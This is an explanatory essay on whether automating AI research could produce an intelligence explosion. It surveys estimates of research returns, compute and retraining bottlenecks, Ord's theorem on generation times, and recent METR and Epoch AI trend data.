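Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer whether the feedback loop would produce explosive growth. If software doubled twice while effort doubled once, r is 2. In that case, if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to software efficiency, they would more than keep up with the growing difficulty.

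Eth and Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The best-documented estimate is for image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The research group Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field.

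| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard type | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It divides the typical yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, 28 percent, by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees, roughly 7 percent. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and Eth and Davidson recommend taking the figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

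They then adjusted the estimates. Developers also improve AI after training it, for example with better prompts and tools, which might double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all the data come from years when researchers also had rapidly growing computing power. The adjustments are informed guesses, and they are larger than most of the differences between fields in the table.

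The final range includes very different futures. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and there is no crowding. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software still becomes about thirty times as capable within a year before slowing further. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the equation gives infinite capability after 81 days. Eth and Davidson don't expect that, because they think r must fall to 0 as software approaches the physical limits of what a given amount of hardware can do. But they see no reason for those limits to lie just above human level.

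Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for language models. When they measured effort by counting published papers, the whole 90 percent range for r was above 1, though they stress that the uncertainty is very large. Counting papers on language also misses much relevant work. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses an important component that came from research on images.

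They also measured effort using OpenAI's spending from 2022 to 2025. Its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting computing at two-thirds and staff at one-third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew threefold. That puts r at about 0.96, very close to the threshold. This method has the opposite fault, because it credits all the progress to OpenAI and ignores the university research that the company uses. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

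Even a perfect estimate of r might not apply after automation. Jones designed his equation for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and a company that suddenly had a million more researchers would be far outside that range. Taken literally, the equation gives nearly infinite progress in five minutes with enough researchers, even though those researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can contribute at once, but this alternative is harder to estimate from data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside steady growth as future work.

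### Whether thought can replace computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas on computers. If software progress needs both thinking and these experiments, adding many more researchers without adding chips might achieve little.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit that no amount of the other can overcome. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what an explosion in software would require in each case, with hardware fixed.

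| Elasticity between labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's weight in research is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves.

Acceleration is also hard to achieve in the middle case. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one-third, which divides r by three and puts all their estimates below 1. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth exponent falls from 1.1 to 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 23 percent longer than the last, instead of 7 percent less time.

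Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the companies switched heavily towards computing, the two inputs must be fairly interchangeable. The study's 27 observations, each for one company in one year, gave an elasticity of 2.58.

They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This suggests that companies couldn't substitute staff for experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, more thinking without more experiments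 would produce no progress.

Data from the same companies and years thus support opposite conclusions, and are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for the split between research and training computing, OpenAI's 2024 ratio of one to three, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption effectively fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". They also guessed some of the wages, and their staff numbers include people who do no research.

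The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If someone finds a way to train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. But the same discovery lets an AI company train a larger flagship model on its existing chips. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the flagship, the company can run no more of them than before.

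Small experiments would get around this if they reliably predicted the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind multiplies the number of experiments only once. For the acceleration to last, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, or find improvements that need almost no experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest that they might, by catching errors before a run starts, stopping it once the result is clear, and choosing more promising ideas. Past growth in computing may also have helped by giving researchers new easy discoveries at each new model size, and these would run out if hardware stayed fixed.

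Ho and Whitfill propose that companies give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and measure how much each group discovers. The results would be much better evidence than 27 observations of past spending. Their other proposal, testing whether discoveries made on small models carry over to the largest ones, is so expensive that few organisations could attempt it.

### Work left for people, and loops outside software

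Thorstad's bottleneck argument applies to labour as well as computing. A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows, so if nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Jones's equation with AI labour leaves this problem out by assuming machines can do every research task.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the remaining human tasks in its model. Better technology provides more AI research per chip and, separately, reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency alone can't overcome the human bottleneck, because the tasks complement one another. But if the share of work that needs people falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up in Thorstad's example rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Bottlenecks therefore stop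 the acceleration only if they last, and estimates of r based on efficiency don't measure how long they will last. The model deliberately excludes shortages of computing power.

Companies can also use AI to design better chips and to build more of them, though building factories takes far longer than changing software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a subjective probability of about 50 percent that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for the loop through chip technology and 80 percent for the loop through chip production.

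*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Progress in each field of research makes the others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A loop that would fade on its own can therefore be part of a system that accelerates. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the economic condition more simply: a dollar spent on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

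Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Thorstad would presumably ask for evidence that they will be, and the simulation can't provide any because it starts with software research already fully automated.

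Forecasts built on models like these can look more precise than they are. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, puts a 60 percent chance on progress accelerating after full automation, but that figure is an input to the model rather than a result. A reader on the discussion site LessWrong objected that most of the paper's estimates seemed to rest on little evidence, and that its formal presentation could hide this.

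### Thorstad against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad disputes a demanding version of the Singularity, in which the general intelligence of machines grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. He finds this implausible to begin with, so he wants unusually strong evidence, and he argues that the two leading philosophical defences don't provide it.

He has two objections to Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person as designers. First, it covers a single moment, which was very favourable because computer science was new and the easy discoveries were still available. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers, and the computers he designed couldn't design anything.

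Chalmers partly answers the second objection with a version of his argument that replaces intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming. But the example still doesn't support that version, because Turing's computer had no such ability to pass on. The first objection is harder to answer with anecdotes. The history of chips at least shows that results can grow faster than effort for a long time. Capacity doubled about 21 times in Bloom and colleagues' data, while Chalmers's hundredfold gain in intelligence takes fewer than seven doublings. The comparison helps only if chip capacity resembles intelligence, which Thorstad denies.

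Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance to improvement plausible, but thinks the gains would be too small to cause an intelligence explosion. One example is having an AI read the Library of Congress. Thorstad points out that humanity already has everything in that library, and that it has "only taken us so far". Bostrom could reply that a machine that had read the whole library would know far more than any one person, but the machine could make that gain only once. Thorstad considers other reasons, such as a single brilliant insight into software, to be restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen.

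Finally, Thorstad criticizes Bostrom's assumption that a system's capacity would double every 18 months under constant human effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. This assumption implies that the system's resistance to improvement is inversely proportional to its capacity. In Bostrom's model, once the system adds its own effort, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18. Thorstad objects that effort to improve chips was never constant, as Bloom and colleagues showed, and that improving hardware is not the same as increasing intelligence.

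The critic is right that the effort wasn't constant, but correcting this mistake changes little. Resistance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed for one more unit of ability, not for one more doubling. Chip makers needed eighteen times as much effort per doubling by the end, but each doubling by then added about a million times as many transistors as the early ones had, so the effort per transistor still fell enormously. If the chip figures replace Bostrom's assumption, and there is no crowding, his growth exponent drops from 2 to about 1.8 and the model reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18. The criticism therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware does.

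### The choice of scale

Thorstad supports this claim by citing the computer scientist Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

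Felten's chess example was an earlier case of the same pattern. Readers had objected that a linear rise in rating points corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten conceded that changing the scale can always turn linear growth into exponential growth, or the reverse, but argued that one scale may still be more natural. Chess officials had adopted the Elo rating long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, and the American federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

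That is a good reason to use the rating for human players, but it doesn't show that a 200-point gain is the same increase in intelligence at every level, let alone the same increase in research ability. One of Felten's readers thought that players can only be ranked from worse to better, and that any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten replied that other tasks have clearer measures, such as the share of images a system gets wrong.

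Felten also pointed out that chess has a ceiling. If a player makes a less than perfect move once in a hundred, and games last fifty moves, the player gets through half of all games without a mistake. That player would score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, which puts perfect play at most about 200 rating points higher. Research by the computer scientist Ken Regan put perfect play at around 3,600 points. The leading programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500 and gaining about 50 a year, so Felten expected progress to level off within a few years on either scale. Progress in image recognition is also limited, because an error rate cannot fall below zero. But these limits come from the tasks, and a system that plays perfect chess may still be able to improve a great deal at designing computers.

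Current measures of AI have the same problem with scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two popular graphs. AI has improved roughly linearly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, but exponentially or faster when measured by the length of the tasks it can complete. If ability were proportional to task length, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the next version, would be larger than all the progress before it.

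Changing the scale can't remove every difference, though. If a quantity reaches infinity in year 10, its logarithm grows much more slowly for most of that time but also reaches infinity in year 10. A quantity that stays finite at every date also stays finite on any scale that doesn't itself contain an infinity. Felten and his critics could therefore keep disagreeing about whether chess progress was linear or exponential by using different scales, but the choice of scale doesn't affect whether a mathematical singularity exists, provided the scale has no ceiling.

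Ord, Eth and Davidson also avoid much of the difficulty by using software efficiency as the level. A doubling then means that the same chips can run twice as many copies of the same researcher. By that measure, chess software had an r of 0.8, which supports Felten's caution about chess without relying on Elo points.

This means the model no longer describes intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also choose to make themselves cleverer. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether including intelligence would raise or lower r. Endless copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would hardly change the world, so cleverer researchers may be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, which would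 lower r.

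## How short the transition could be

Whether progress accelerates and how long the transition lasts are separate questions. If the first doubling of ability takes a week and each later one takes 7 percent longer than the last, progress is slowing down, but ten doublings still take only 14 weeks. If the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes 7 percent less time than the last, progress is heading for a mathematical singularity, but ten doublings take 37 years. Returns to research determine whether the doublings get shorter. The length of the transition also depends on how quickly the feedback loop runs when machines take it over, and on how much faster it can get after that.

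### Improvement in rounds

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the fact that each cycle of a feedback loop takes time. Most models of self-improvement instead treat progress as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the system a better researcher. If a microphone stands thirty metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the feedback howl gets louder in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes the howl well enough because the steps are too short to notice, but in AI development a step can last months or years.

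Suppose a system starts at level 1 and its yearly improvement equals the square of its level. If the improvements help with research continuously, the growth exponent is 2 and the level reaches infinity after exactly one year. If they help only once a year, when the developers finish a successor, the level is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This growth is faster than any exponential curve, but the level is finite at every date.

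Larger gains per round can't change that, because only a limited number of finite gains can fit before any given date. The same is true if the generation time keeps falling but never goes below some minimum, even one second.

### What it takes to reach infinity

Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. The gains must also add up to an infinite total, so that the level passes every limit.

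The generation time must shrink towards zero, and it must do so quickly. The table compares generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years with generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … years.

| Rounds completed | Years taken with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Years taken with 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.998 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | just under 2 |
| Infinitely many | never finishes | 2 |

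The condition on gains is much easier to meet. A system that adds the same amount every round meets it, and so does one whose gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on do not meet it, because their total never exceeds 2.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies the system's level by 2 to the power of that level. A system at level 10 would go to 10,240 in one round and to a number with more than 3,000 digits in the next. But if the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, even this system doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

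The theorem also shows that a mathematical singularity can be a poor guide to the size of a transition. Take a system that starts at level 1 and gains 1, 1/2, 1/3 … in rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years. It reaches infinity after two years, but one minute before then it has completed 20 rounds and reached only about level 4.6. A system that doubled every round would become about a thousand times better in under three years, even with the generation times that never add up to a finite total.

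### Generation time and doubling time

Doubling time combines the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings per round

A loop that doubles ability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. In the system that went from 1 to 3.3 million in five yearly rounds, the last round brought almost eleven doublings. Its doubling time had fallen from a year to just over a month, while its generation time stayed at one year. A doubling time that falls towards zero shows that growth is faster than exponential, but only the generation time shows whether it can reach infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff's four-year model reaches infinity because faster computers shorten the rounds.

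Ord's example of the difference is a measure of AI ability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 points a month, ability is about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 80 million times after two, but it never becomes infinite. In many economists' models, the first three months would be the beginning of hyperbolic growth, which requires the growth rate to rise in proportion to some power of the level. Here, between the first month and the twelfth, the level rises about 280-fold and the growth rate only twelvefold.

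Three months of data aren't enough to distinguish these futures. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve. Returns to research above 1 are therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how those returns are changing and at how far developers can cut the generation time, which he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report.

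Outsiders now see mostly release dates, which are a poor substitute for generation times. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's progress and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But a company can release several models based on one training run, or hold a finished model back for months. A shorter generation time should lead to more frequent launches, but launches could also become more frequent without it.

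### Four phases

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If each round improves the system by about the same percentage, he expects an explosion to go through four phases.

1. People do the research, and growth is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a machine's pace.
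4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose every round doubles ability, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before. If there is no minimum time per round, ability becomes infinite after five years.

| Shortest possible round | Level after five years | Growth per year from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,048 | 16-fold |
| 1 month | about 65,000 | about 4,100-fold |
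| 1 week | about 4.2 million | 52 doublings |
| No minimum | infinite | |

All four cases are identical for almost four years. Even in the slowest case, growth in ability accelerates from twofold a year at the beginning to sixteenfold a year at the end. The minimum determines how extreme the third phase becomes.

Progress could also reach its ceiling earlier than people often assume. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far below the best possible AI. Some skills may be missing from any data an AI could obtain during an explosion. An explosion that hit one of these limits would stop well short of perfect reasoning, and explosions that began from different systems might end at different levels.

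### Training runs

The shortest generation time depends on which improvement loop is running. Ord estimates that inventing a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting a model's scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, can take seconds.

The quickest loops change only a small part of the system. Ord expects an AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to make some gains and then stop improving, because the model inside stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, notes that a loop can keep producing better systems while the method that produces them stays fixed, so a gain in one round doesn't guarantee a gain in the next.

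Training a new model takes much longer. When Davidson examined this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a leading model took about three months to train.

Davidson answers that developers can use some of their progress to shorten training. With a method twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. He estimated that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training time also has to halve to match the faster pace, which uses one more doubling, so the number rises from five to six.

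Retraining adds a fairly small delay. If the first doubling of software takes a month, the whole sequence takes 7.7 months when the pace doubles every five doublings, and 9.2 months when retraining raises that to six. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would lengthen the sequence from 2 months to 3.4. These figures assume that developers can finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips at once. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

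He also built a simple simulation in which AI takes over research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. Software is then improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table shows how many months pass before ability becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | If the first run takes 30 days | If the first run takes 100 days |
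|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take roughly three times as long, and Davidson concludes that it would probably last more than ten months. An explosion that starts suddenly would be slower, because companies that saw it coming would have shortened their training runs beforehand. By Ord's theorem, the infinities in the table also require retraining time to become arbitrarily short. The figures are better understood as the time needed to make very large progress than as the date of an endpoint.

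Until recently, training runs for leading language models were getting longer. Epoch AI found that their length had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. At that rate of growth, the largest runs would reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

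The same reasoning favours shorter runs when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that each year software efficiency triples and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold. If software efficiency doubled every month instead, as it roughly does at the start of Davidson's simulation, the longest sensible run would be about six weeks. Developers would then have a strong reason to cut training time even if no one were planning for an explosion, which makes the 30-day column more believable than the 100-day one.

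Some improvements, such as better prompts or more efficient ways to run a finished model, need no new training run. The retraining columns exclude these improvements, but Davidson thinks large gains from them could allow a very fast takeoff. If Ord is right that feedback loops based on such improvements soon run out, they would provide a burst of progress between training runs, but lasting acceleration would still depend on the runs.

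### Experiments and data

New models also need training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two ways in which this could slow the loop. First, AI companies now improve their training data by drawing on human experts and human-made software, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. Second, AI learned today's research methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When it invents a new method, there will be no similar collection to learn from, so it may use that method less well than it used the human ones.

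The essay argues that both problems make each step harder by roughly the same proportion, so every step might take 50 percent longer, but progress would still accelerate. Steps that would have taken 6, 3, 1.5, … months would take 9, 4.5, 2.25, … months, and the total would rise from 12 months to 18.

This conclusion depends on the delay being proportional. If each step instead needed a fixed two months to collect data or finish an experiment, the steps would take 8, 5, 3.5, 2.75 … months and never less than two. This minimum generation time would turn the explosion into exponential growth if each step brought the same proportional gain. Some experiments will get shorter as software improves, but others may not. A test of whether an AI system can carry out a six-month project without supervision might take much less than six months if the system works quickly, but not if the project involves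 waiting for customers, suppliers or laboratory animals.

For jobs outside AI research, the essay predicts that AI will first invent a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs, after which developers could gather the remaining data in a few months. Sceptics reply that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies can't let their models practise most jobs without first deploying them. The disagreement is hard to settle in advance because the learning method doesn't exist yet. People show that such learning is possible, but they usually need years of practice to become experts.

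### Tests in the physical world

Physical tests are the slowest part of many other kinds of research. In *Thinkism*, Kelly imagines that someone recognises the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He is arguing against a scenario like Yudkowsky's, in which the AI orders custom proteins and within days has the parts for a nanotechnology factory.

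Kelly calls the mistake behind this scenario "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. No one can work out how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations help, but people have to check them against the real systems, which run at their own speed.

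One reader replied that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already use detailed digital models of the world, and that when researchers experiment on such a model, "the experimentation on the model IS the thinking". This is true to the extent that the model is accurate. But without a model that reliably predicts whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice, researchers still have to wait two or three years for the mice to die. A very intelligent AI could test a thousand drugs at once and choose them far better, so it might need one round of experiments where people would need ten, but that round would still take years.

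Kelly makes a good case against an overnight transformation of medicine or manufacturing, but not against a short transition, and he accepts that AI could greatly speed up discovery. His examples come from fields that study slow processes, whereas AI researchers study programs and run most of their experiments on computers. AI could therefore become far more capable within a few years while cures for ageing were still decades away, so Kelly and someone who expects an explosion in software could both be right.

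Chips lie between these cases. AI can design a better chip for an existing factory much sooner than anyone can develop a new manufacturing process, so feedback loops through hardware also run at several speeds. An explosion confined to software could be over before the next type of factory opened. If software reached its limits before then, further progress would have to wait for the factories.

### Years of progress in one year

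In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden ran a model many times with different values for the initial speed-up from full automation, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a roughly 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including gains from better and more numerous chips, although only software improves in the model.

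These estimates fall between a fizzle and the runaway that Good expected, but they depend heavily on guesses. To estimate the limits of software, Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain a system could become, then had others review the results. He later agreed in a comment that the real uncertainty about those limits is much wider than the model's range, so the model probably understates the chance of very dramatic explosions. Higher limits would give acceleration more time to build up, but training and experiments would still restrict how fast the feedback loop could run.

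The world could make a decade of progress in a year without continued acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace. Progress would follow the same basic curve, only ten times as fast. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, unless AI sped up their work too. A rival company six months behind with the same tools would be five years behind, measured in progress at the old pace. If ability had been doubling every two years, going from human level to a hundred times human level would take 16 months instead of 13 years, and growth would be exponential throughout.

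## Whether AI progress has already departed from its earlier trend

Large breaks from trend are uncommon in technology. When AI Impacts assessed the prospects for AI, it had verified only about five advances that each equaled more than ten years of earlier progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* later covered 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress on at least one measure. The early count suggested fewer, but some of the trends run for centuries, so a large break in any given year was still unlikely.

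AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect more breaks in trend from AI than from other technologies. It rejected the argument that a company could cause a break by making thousands of copies of the first human-level system at once. Companies can copy any software, but this seldom causes a break, because the copies usually replace a slightly worse program already in wide use. But AI Impacts listed findings that would make it expect more breaks from AI, including a substantial break in recent AI progress on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

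Feedback could also show up as a rising pace of progress, without any jump. The main public records for checking whether the pace has risen are METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and, since November 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss figures.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

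*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the longest time horizon of any AI model, a measure of how long a task it can complete, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

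Most of this change seems to have happened before 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for several periods, using both the original tasks and a revised set.

| Period | Doubling time on the original tasks | Doubling time on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
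| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, matches the pace since 2024 on METR's original tasks and is slower than the pace on the revised ones. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again since January, but it shows no sign that the doubling time kept falling during 2026. The record looks more like a move from one exponential trend to a steeper one.

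The choice of tasks also affects the result. The January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models had not changed. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent. The data on long tasks are particularly weak, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

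*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in the human times matter. A consistent error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, equivalent to about four months of progress at the present pace. But such an error moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

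The shift to a shorter doubling time may have been gradual. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he saw no very large jumps.

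Most of the tasks behind these figures have answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgment, so the time horizon may overstate how close AI is to running the whole feedback loop.

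### An infinite time horizon

An AI system's time horizon could become infinite without the system having unlimited intelligence. Ord compares the time horizon to the engineer's "mean time between failures", which is how long a machine runs, on average, before something goes wrong. Suppose a system has the same chance of ruining a task in every hour of work. If that chance fell in a straight line from 10 percent to zero over ten months, the time horizon would become infinite at the end of the ten months.

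| Month | Chance of failure per hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 hours |
| 5 | 5% | 13.5 hours |
| 9 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 693 hours |
| 10 | 0% | infinite |

The horizon grows almost exactly hyperbolically and has a mathematical singularity in month 10, but the only change in the system that month is that it stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind. Ord points out that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons would therefore be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless other measures of ability, or the speed of research, also accelerated.

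### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many tests, so it depends less on a single kind of task. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, up from the previous record of 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. The gain put the model above the trend, but AI Impacts requires a jump equal to ten years of progress for even a moderate break.

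A change of pace is easier to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a complicated curve that fits the past well but predicts badly.

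Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score for mathematics. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. The hyperbola did not give the best predictions, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out an accelerating curve.

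The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses unusual machine-learning problems, gives each model only five attempts and allows no outside tools. Companies had concentrated on programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. Epoch AI therefore thinks the acceleration may be narrower than the main figures suggest, although it had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure.

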